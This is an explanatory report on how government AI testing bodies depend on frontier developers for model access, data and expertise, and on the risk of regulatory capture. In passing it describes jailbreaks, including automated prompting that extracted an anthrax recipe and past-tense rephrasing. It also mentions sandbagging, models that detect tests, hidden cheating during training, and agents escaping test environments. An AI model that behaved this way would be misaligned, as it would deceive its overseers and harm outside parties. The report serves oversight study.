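# Government dependence on AI companies for the technical oversight of frontier models

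## The public bodies that test frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, known as developers, train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 a number of governments have set up bodies to examine frontier models, mainly out of concern that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could escape human control. The most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. All three rely on the developers, who built the models and keep the most capable of them on computers they own or rent. The three bodies differ in how much they rely on developers and in how much that reliance weakens their checks.

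### What oversight requires

Technical oversight of a frontier model requires a government to learn that the model exists, test what it can do, judge whether the developer's safeguards work, and act on what it finds.

The first part can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, since a developer can train a model and use it internally before announcing it. Even an announced model may stay closed to outsiders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

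Testing mostly consists of evaluations, which are sets of tasks that show what a model can do and how it tends to behave. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), UK AISI's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes what these evaluations cover. Evaluators look for abilities that a malicious user could exploit, such as help with hacking or weapons, and for harms to society, such as manipulation and bias. They also test the system's security and look for tendencies that could lead to a loss of control, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself to other machines. Testing by outsiders before public release is called pre-deployment testing. The paper also warns that evaluators may underestimate a model, so a low score is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

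A model may be able to explain how to make a poison but refuse to, because its developer has trained it to refuse or added a filter. To check whether these safeguards work, testers use a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The New York Times watched four red-team experts in London ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

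It is usually up to somebody else to act on such a result. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that his colleagues share their findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The team cannot order a fix or delay the release. Other parts of a government may have stronger powers. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI is part of that department, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

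All of this takes information, model access, computing power and people, and developers hold most of each.

AI companies know how they trained a model, which tests they ran on it and how it did. In 2023, the founding paper of the UK's AI Safety Institute observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that governments could not verify the results. This was a large part of the case for creating the institute.

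A tester's access to a model depends on who has its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and a government with enough hardware can test these open-weight models without asking permission. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so testers see only what the developer allows. Black-box access lets them see only the model's outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect the weights or the model's internal activity.

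Testing takes computing power because every task and every attempted attack requires running the model again. The UK is comparatively well equipped, since its AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. These resources help with research and with open-weight models, but a closed model normally runs on systems the developer controls, where its weights are stored.

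Developers want to hire the same people government needs to design and interpret these tests. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit testing experts because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

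A serious test of whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon requires secret knowledge about such weapons, which governments have and developers lack. The UK's founding paper argued that for this reason only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions. Developers therefore also depend on governments to some extent, though only in a few fields.

### Two testing bodies and a regulator

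The UK set up the first public body to test frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. Ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The institute took its present name in February 2025.

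UK AISI is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper gave it the job of evaluating advanced models, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis. The paper said the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. The institute tests models before release because developers have agreed to let it.

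President Biden's administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre would put more emphasis on American competitiveness and on security flaws in foreign models, while continuing to make voluntary agreements with developers.

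The centre changed its name a second time in autumn 2026, after Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The rest of this report uses the earlier acronym, CAISI, for both periods, because most of the centre's work and most writing about it appeared under that name.

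CAISI describes itself as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director, and as the US government's main point of contact for companies that want their systems tested. Leading companies take part voluntarily. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and Transformer notes that neither federal agencies nor developers have any legal duty to heed it. An administration can therefore reshape the centre quickly. By November 2026, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI has somewhat more freedom with open-weight models, at least on access. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

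The EU AI Office does some work similar to that of the two institutes, but it is also a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which launched it in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The office has a unit for AI safety, and Araujo and colleagues count the evaluation of general-purpose models among its core activities. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act against the developers of such models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

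The distinction matters most when a developer refuses to let a public body examine a model. UK AISI and CAISI then have no legal recourse, while the AI Office can demand access and seek a fine if the company still refuses. But a body without powers may find it easier to stay on good terms with companies. UK AISI credits its close collaboration with developers for what it calls "privileged access to their development approaches", and a company may well talk more freely to testers who cannot punish it. Araujo and colleagues record that critics of the early institutes worried this closeness might affect the testers' impartiality.

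### Budgets and staff

The table gives each body's most recent figures, except for the EU funding figure, which dates from the office's creation. The EU staff numbers come from a Commission official whom Soares (2026) quotes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Powers over developers | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
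| UK AISI | £66m per financial year, before an extra £120m announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | None; tests by agreement | AI Security Institute |
| CAISI | $10m appropriation in fiscal 2026; about $15m with a loan | No current figure; about a dozen in 2024 | None; tests by agreement | FedScoop, Transformer, Araujo and colleagues |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m in set-up funding (2024) | 38 in the AI safety team, 145 in the whole office (July 2026) | Since 2 August 2026: can demand information and model access, order corrective measures and impose fines | Soares, Araujo and colleagues |

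The EU body has the strongest powers but far fewer people working on model safety than UK AISI, which has no powers. The gap may be wider than the table shows. The UK figure counts only technical staff and excludes the institute's policy, operations and strategy teams. The EU figure counts a whole team of 38, and it is unclear how many of them can run an evaluation.

Press reports in the days before the Act's enforcement powers took effect differed slightly on the size of the EU unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, gave 37. The difference is probably due to staff joining between the two counts. The unit struggled to find a leader and had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then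 appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

The AI Office may gain 38 staff. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described this expansion as already under way, but according to Soares, the Commission has only proposed the posts, and they depend on the EU's budget for 2027. They would be for the office's enforcement work, so they would not necessarily double the safety team, which also happens to have 38 people.

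There is no official headcount for CAISI. Its careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, describes six small teams, for agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. It gives no staff numbers and lists every team as not hiring. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that refers to the roughly 100 employees that The New York Times counted in London, CAISI has at most about 33. If it includes more of the British institute's non-technical staff, the limit is somewhat higher. CAISI has probably grown since 2024, when it had about a dozen people, but it still has a few dozen at most.

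Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Most of the difference comes from a loan to CAISI. Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the two previous years. CAISI also received a $10 million loan, split across two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives CAISI about $15 million for 2026.

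The New York Times converts £360 million to about $480 million, or $1.33 to the pound, which makes £66 million about $88 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times", and 8.8 times $10 million, a little above the Associated Press's figure. Mint's *AI oversight* also compares £66 million a year with $10 million, leaving out the loan. The lower ratio is the better guide to what CAISI can spend in 2026, but because the loan runs out, the higher ratio is a better guide to its regular funding.

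The UK institute's £360 million of government backing covers several years, so it is not directly comparable with CAISI's $10 million for one year. The New York Times mentions both figures in the same sentence, and dividing one by the other after currency conversion gives a misleading ratio of 48. The £240 million that the Chancellor pledged at the 2025 Spending Review, as Out-Law News reported, also covers several years.

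The figures are also about to change. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI but did not state the period it covers (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year and raise the institute's budget to about 14 times CAISI's regular appropriation. In Washington, a bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would give CAISI $20 million a year. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he had withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would require.

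## What the companies know that governments do not

Some of what a government needs to know about a frontier model is known only inside the company that built it, and a bigger testing budget alone does not change that. Part of this knowledge is facts the company could write down and hand over. The rest is practical skill, which is much harder to pass on.

### What stays inside the company

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the main gaps in what governments know. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, its internal test results and the safety problems that arose during development. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any available to the public. Regulators have no independent way to find out which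 of these models exist, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about training data, such as protecting intellectual property and staying ahead of rivals, though Bengio and colleagues note that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The data matter to a safety tester because they shape what a model can do. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can stop a model from learning about biological threats. If a tester knows that a developer did this, they have good reason to believe that a low score on questions about pathogens reflects a lack of knowledge. Otherwise, the score could also mean that the model was refusing to answer or that the test was bad.

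Internal test results are also useful to governments, because a developer tests a model many times before release and can choose which results to publish. A government that sees one good result cannot tell how many bad ones came before it. Knowing which problems the developer has already fixed also helps testers decide where to look for incomplete fixes.

Outsiders cannot fill these gaps by building a similar model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

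In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied court disputes over AI and other automated systems and identified seven things that companies have and outsiders lack. A company could share four of them: the model, its data, internal documentation of design decisions, and logs of how the system has behaved in use. The other three are the expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the tools and systems for running analyses) that outsiders need to make sense of what they receive. Cen and colleagues point out that these three get much less attention than access to models and data, although they matter just as much.

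Outsiders with access to a company's data can still depend on the company's systems to examine it, as the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows. OpenAI gave the newspaper's lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data for Times articles. After the newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours on the work, all the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspaper's side had used the machine.

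Many litigants never get that far, because a court asks them to show why they need access to a system, which they cannot do without first seeing it. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". A testing body without legal powers has a milder version of this problem, because it can ask a developer for a document or a set of results only if it knows or guesses that they exist.

One kind of access can often replace another. Cen and colleagues argue that someone who cannot inspect a model's internals may learn nearly as much by running many queries, if they have enough computing power and logs of real use. This helps governments that have their own computers and staff, but it helps less when the company also controls the substitute forms of access.

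Written descriptions are a poor substitute for inspecting a system when the problem lies in how the developer built it. Two American programs for analysing DNA evidence, TrueAllele and FST, use the same general method. Experts could examine FST's source code only because a court had ordered its release. They found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA, an undocumented choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. A New Jersey court later granted a defendant access to TrueAllele's code, partly because of the FST findings. A frontier model involves many more such choices than a DNA program, so a developer's published account of its method could leave out even more.

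### Skill that documents do not carry

A government could receive every file a developer has and still not know how to get the best performance out of the model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains why in a budget proposal for CAISI. A model's score increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work into steps, and evaluators have to experiment to find the best setup. They may then need to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Developers' staff practise this every day on their own models.

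Sociologists of science distinguish interactional expertise from contributory expertise. Interactional expertise comes from reading and from long contact with specialists. A regulator who has it can follow a developer's explanation, notice an evasive answer and ask for the right test. Contributory expertise comes from doing the work, which here means training models, watching training runs fail and finding out why. Someone with only interactional expertise can question a developer's account but may not be able to produce an independent one.

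Much of oversight requires only the ability to hold a well-informed conversation, but anticipating new risks may require more. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, suggests that only people close to frontier development may be able to do it. He gives no direct evidence for this, but it is plausible, since people who work on the next model see its abilities months before anyone else does.

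Testing, however, is a practical skill that people can learn without training a frontier model. OpenAI's engineers knew more about how their newest chatbot worked than UK AISI's red team did, but the red team still found a way past its safeguards that the engineers had missed or failed to close.

The US government often lacks people with the expertise to discuss frontier AI. IFP reports that policymakers seldom get briefings on the subject because too few experts are available to give them, and that the briefings they do get tend to be "high-level and sanitized". For example, it says nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on classified government networks have exploitable flaws. This is a gap in the government's knowledge of its own systems, so more openness from developers would only partly help.

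Some important facts about frontier models are unknown even to their developers. Bengio and colleagues treat these gaps in the science as a separate problem from company secrecy. Computer scientists cannot yet give reliable, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Performance on tests often fails to predict behaviour in real use, and in some experiments models have done worse on a test than they could have, which is known as sandbagging. Even with full disclosure, a government would therefore know only as much as the developer, which is still too little to certify that a model is safe.

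### Whether dependence undoes the check

There is a pessimistic argument that none of these bodies can really check the industry. A state can only oversee what it understands. The companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models and hold most of the information about them, so the state has to learn from the companies, and its judgements come to reflect what they chose to tell it. Eventually the state and the companies govern together, and nobody outside the arrangement can check either of them.

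The expertise that oversight requires varies greatly with the task. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time is close to ordinary auditing, while judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. AI evaluators have nothing comparable to count. Their tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, so a less skilled evaluator will miss more.

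Rost goes further and suggests that disclosure helps less and less as models become more capable than the people overseeing them. He presents this as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone, and acknowledges that the cases with the most capable models may simply have weaker institutions. If he is right, the developers' own staff would face the same difficulty, so the hypothesis is a reason to worry about anyone's ability to oversee very capable AI and has little to do with whether governments depend on companies.

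The companies hold most, but not all, of the relevant expertise. Governments have secret knowledge about weapons, and UK AISI has its own technical staff. Outside researchers also find flaws in models after release. Some showed that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get around a model's safety training, an attack that requires no inside knowledge.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that governments that depend on companies for knowledge govern jointly with them. Tax authorities get most of their facts from the people they tax, but we do not usually think of them as governing jointly with taxpayers, because the law sets what taxpayers owe and the authorities can penalise those who hide it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists other agencies that routinely obtain confidential information, including drug regulators, who inspect factories, and antitrust officials,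 who can subpoena commercial records. According to the paper, AI differs because governments have not decided whether and how to regulate it, and so have no settled view of which information they are entitled to.

Legal authority to demand information does not guarantee honest answers. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that banks tend to game the stress tests regulators use to see whether they could survive a crisis, and that AI companies might have similar room to manipulate what they share. A regulator therefore also needs some ability to check what it receives.

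The pessimistic argument is most convincing when a government can neither demand information nor check it. By that standard, CAISI is in the worst position of the three bodies, because it has no power to demand information and few staff to check it. UK AISI can check a good deal for itself, and the EU AI Office can demand information.

von Knebel accepts that regulators need the industry's expertise and that seeking it exposes them to capture, but he rejects the idea that they must choose between isolation and dependence. They can build their own capacity and draw on outside knowledge under safeguards. This is a sound reply in principle, although it assumes that governments will pay for the capacity, and he himself observes that underfunded regulators lean more heavily on the companies they oversee.

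Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, has similar worries but would rather leave AI mostly to general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which courts develop case by case. He expects large technology companies to shape any rules written specially for them, and cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit.

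Dickinson's approach would reduce the companies' influence over rule-making, but judges would depend on them for evidence much as regulators do now. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which a party fought for access to TrueAllele's source code and found that the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one Californian case, the court relied on expert testimony and published studies that came largely from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it.

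### Kinds and degrees of capture

Researchers call this danger regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the standard modern treatment, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that people often allege capture without showing what caused it. Their definition requires that regulation repeatedly favours the industry over the public and that the industry acted to bring this about. By that definition, a mistake that a regulator makes because nobody understands the technology is not capture.

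von Knebel describes three routes to capture. Material capture works through money and careers, including campaign donations and the prospect of a job in the industry. Cultural capture works through social ties: officials come to see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to their status or feel loyal to them. A testing body that recruits from developers and works with them every week is exposed to this even if nobody ever offers anyone a favour.

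Information capture is the form of regulatory capture most closely tied to technical dependence. Companies can overwhelm a regulator with complicated material, or show it only a favourable selection of what they have. The regulator needs staff who can sort through the material to counter the first tactic, and either the power to demand more information or another source of it to counter the second.

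Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when regulation does the public more harm than good, and weak when regulation still helps the public but less than it could. They think most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, but suspect that strong capture is far less common.

Suppose a testing body delays an embarrassing report as a favour to a developer, but the developer fixes the flaws the testers found. That is weak capture, because the public is still better off than if nobody had tested the model. It would become strong capture if the body approved dangerous models and others relaxed their own precautions as a result. UK AISI has some protection against this because it does not declare any system safe, although companies could still mention its involvement in a way that reassures customers.

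If capture is weak, abolishing the regulator would leave the public worse off. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, similarly argues that capture always needs addressing but is rarely a good enough reason to dismantle a whole regulatory regime. It also warns that capture is hard to measure.

An agency's agreement with industry is weak evidence of capture, since a company can be right. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) proposes presuming capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies put forward. This test could eventually work for the EU AI Office. It is harder to apply to UK AISI and CAISI, which do not set rules for developers. For them, it would make more sense to look at which tests they run, which results they publish, and whether companies influenced either.

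### A model of biased advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a listener can learn from an adviser who knows more and has different interests. Its model fits quite well when a developer advises a regulator whose decision it wants to influence.

Suppose the true risk from a frontier model is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows θ. It sends the regulator a message, and the regulator then chooses a level of precaution, y. The regulator wants precaution to match the risk, so its loss is (y − θ)². The company wants the regulator to act as if the risk were lower by b, so the company's loss is (y − (θ − b))². The message itself does not affect either loss, and the regulator cannot check it.

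The company cannot credibly report an exact number. Suppose b is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.50. If the regulator believed whatever it heard, the company would report 0.45. A regulator who expected this would add 0.05 to every report, so the company would report 0.40 instead, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that the company can credibly report only that the risk lies within a certain range. The regulator then sets precaution at the middle of that range. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

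The ranges must be set so that the company never gains by sending the wrong message. At the boundary between two ranges, it must be indifferent between the regulator's two possible responses. With squared losses, each range must therefore be 4b longer than the next one up. With N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must be less than 1 for the ranges to fit. The largest N that meets this condition is the greatest number of different messages the company can usefully send.

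For b = 0.05, the company can send three messages, because three ranges require 0.6 and four would require 1.2. "Low risk" covers 0 to about 0.53, "medium risk" covers about 0.53 to 0.87, and "high risk" covers everything above that. The regulator responds with precaution of about 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93, respectively.

A small conflict of interest makes a company's reassurance very vague, since the regulator hears "low risk" whether the true figure is 0.05 or 0.50. A "high risk" warning is much more precise, because a company that wants less precaution has little reason to exaggerate the danger. By this reasoning, a regulator should learn more from a company's warning than from its reassurance.

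The table shows how quickly advice loses value as b grows. The typical error is the square root of the regulator's average squared loss.

| Conflict of interest (b) | Usable messages | Range covered by the lowest-risk message | Typical error with the company's advice | Error if the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
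| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

When b reaches 0.25, only one message is left, so it conveys nothing. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a formula for the values of b at which the number of messages drops, and this formula yields the same cut-off.

The last column lends some support to the pessimistic argument about dependence. If the regulator let the company choose the level of precaution, the level would always be too low by b, but in every row that error is smaller than the one the regulator makes when it decides for itself on the company's advice. A regulator that can check nothing may therefore have a sensible reason to defer, even if nobody has captured it. But this conclusion depends on the conflict of interest being modest, with b below about 0.29, and on losses growing only with the square of the error. If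 too little precaution could cause a catastrophe, deferring to a company that always prefers less precaution would look much worse.

The model also assumes that the regulator cannot verify any claim, hears from the company only once and has no other adviser. Changing any of these assumptions can improve the regulator's position considerably.

Verification has the largest effect. Economists have studied a version in which the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie, an approach that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose a developer can prove its model's risk with test results that the regulator can authenticate. The developer of a very safe model will disclose its results, because otherwise the regulator would group it with developers of riskier models. Once the safest developers have disclosed, silence looks worse, so the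 next safest disclose too, and this continues until only the developer of the most dangerous model has nothing to gain from disclosing. The regulator therefore learns every model's risk, provided it treats silence as a sign of high risk.

In practice, a regulator must also know that the company has something to disclose. If a test result is missing, the result may have been bad or the company may never have run the test. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a decision-maker can get all the relevant information from interested parties, even without competition between them, if it thinks strategically and knows enough about the subject and the parties' interests. A regulator therefore needs expertise even to interpret what a company leaves out.

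Competing advisers can make up for some missing expertise. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is poorly informed, but that it can be enough if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. The underlying condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that whatever the truth is, at least one adviser who can prove it must want it known.

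Rival developers can only partly supply the information that regulators lack. OpenAI might be glad for a regulator to hear about a flaw in an Anthropic model, but it will rarely have proof of a flaw in a model that Anthropic has not released. The two companies may well want to tell the regulator the same thing about whether frontier models as a whole need stricter rules. Independent evaluators have more reason to report bad news, as long as they have access to the model and do not depend on the developer for future work.

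Reputation can help when the same company advises the regulator repeatedly. A regulator that catches a company misleading it can distrust the company's later reports or ask for more evidence. But some of these threats are not credible, because both sides would prefer to forget the dispute and carry on. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that when the parties can renegotiate in this way, the most a regulator can gain from advice falls as the conflict of interest grows, but stays above what it would get with no information, however large the conflict.

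For frontier AI, reputation is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It works only if the regulator eventually learns the truth, and a model with an undetected dangerous ability may never cause an incident that reveals it. A testing body that relies on voluntary access also has trouble punishing a company, since it could lose access to the next model after a serious quarrel.

Nolan McCarty's *new working paper* (2011), a short post by a Princeton political scientist who had been studying the financial crisis, argues that policy tends to favour the regulated industry where policymaking is complex. His later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, models a legislature that must decide whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about this only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.

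AI oversight already looks somewhat like this. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These set out how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A regulator that mainly checks whether each company follows its own framework lets the company decide which dangers count and how much risk is acceptable. McCarty assumes that officials find it very hard to develop their own expertise, but UK AISI already has enough to test a chatbot's safeguards itself, regardless of what is in the developer's framework.

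## Access to models before release

Anyone can test a chatbot's safeguards once it is public. To test a model before release, UK AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements with the developer for access. The developer makes most of the decisions that determine what these tests can find, although the White House took over some of those decisions in 2026.

### The agreements

CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to its "major new models" before and after public release, and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally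 binding.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A change of president was therefore enough to alter the terms without a new law. Neither announcement names Meta, which also trains large models.

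UK AISI operates similarly. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute has "long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is a lot for a body with a few dozen staff at most. But the agreements also cover tests after release and other research, so some of the evaluations may not have been pre-deployment tests. The total also doesn't show how long each evaluation took or how thorough it was.

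### What the developer hands over

The developer decides which version of a model the testers get, and often keeps adjusting the model until shortly before release. Testers who receive an early version have more time, but they may miss a problem that a later change introduces. Testers who receive the final version can test what the public will use, but by then the developer has probably set a launch date and has little time to fix anything.

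The developer also largely controls the timetable, since NIST's announcements set no minimum period for a test. A short period is sometimes enough, as when UK AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It is much less adequate for showing that a model cannot do something. If testers have time for ten attempts at a long simulated cyberattack, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of four would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 3% or more with similar confidence would take roughly 100 failures in a row. Even a low success rate matters because a real attacker may have time for thousands of attempts and need only one to work.

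Developers also choose whether to reduce or remove a model's safeguards before giving it to CAISI for testing. NIST reports that they "frequently" do, which implies that they sometimes do not. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. Tests of weapons-related capabilities may require both.

### What each kind of access can reveal

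Suppose a model gives no useful answer to any question about making a nerve agent. A black-box tester who has the public version can conclude only that these attempts failed, and cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. But if one attempt succeeds, the tester has proved, without deeper access, that the safeguards can fail.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards removes most of this ambiguity, because the model seldom refuses and the tester can measure its capabilities. The result indicates how much harm could follow if somebody got past the safeguards or stole the weights. This helps a government judge how strong the safeguards need to be, but measuring their actual strength requires a separate test of the public version.

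The tester also has to trust the developer's account of which safeguards it removed. A developer can easily switch off a filter that runs alongside the model, but refusals learned in training are harder to remove completely, and testers would find it difficult to tell from the outputs alone whether some remain. Any that did would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

White-box access is most useful when a model might behave differently because it is being tested. The New York Times reports that UK AISI studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. A black-box tester can judge this only from what the model writes. White-box testers can also look for signs of it in the model's internal activity, and they can train the model on a dangerous task to see whether it has an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out.

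Even with white-box access, testers cannot prove that a model is safe, because researchers cannot yet reliably interpret a model's internal activity. Testers can, however, use this access to challenge a reassuring result. NIST's 2026 announcement mentions reduced safeguards but not weights or internal activity, so CAISI's access may well be mostly black-box.

### Risks that arise before the final version

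Some risks arise before there is a finished model to test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic admitted that its own agents had escaped from testing environments and breached outside organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A government test scheduled around a release date is unlikely to prevent this kind of damage, because it happens during the company's own testing.

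Testers who examine only the final version of a model can also miss how it came to behave as it does. Suppose a model learns to cheat on its training tasks and the developer then trains it to stop. It may have stopped, or it may have learned to cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught. The final version would pass the tests either way, but testers who also had saved copies from several stages of training could see when the cheating appeared and what made it go away.

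Governments do not seem to get these saved copies routinely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give the copies, source code and training data to four private evaluators.

Models in internal use may also go untested by governments. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, but NIST describes the agreements with developers as centered on public release. A developer could argue that they do not cover a model it plans to use only internally.

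### What UK AISI found

UK AISI has still learned a good deal from the access it had. In spring 2026 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's computer network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and The New York Times reports that the models could complete it much more quickly.

The number of steps matters because mistakes accumulate. An attacker who gets each step right 95% of the time, with no second attempts, would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 72%. A model therefore has to be very reliable or good at recovering from its mistakes to finish such an attack, and testing hacking skills separately might not reveal either quality. However, a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, particularly if nobody is defending the simulated network.

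The institute's most widely cited result concerned Anthropic's Mythos. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the April announcement. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* reported that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The letter also gave the institute's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

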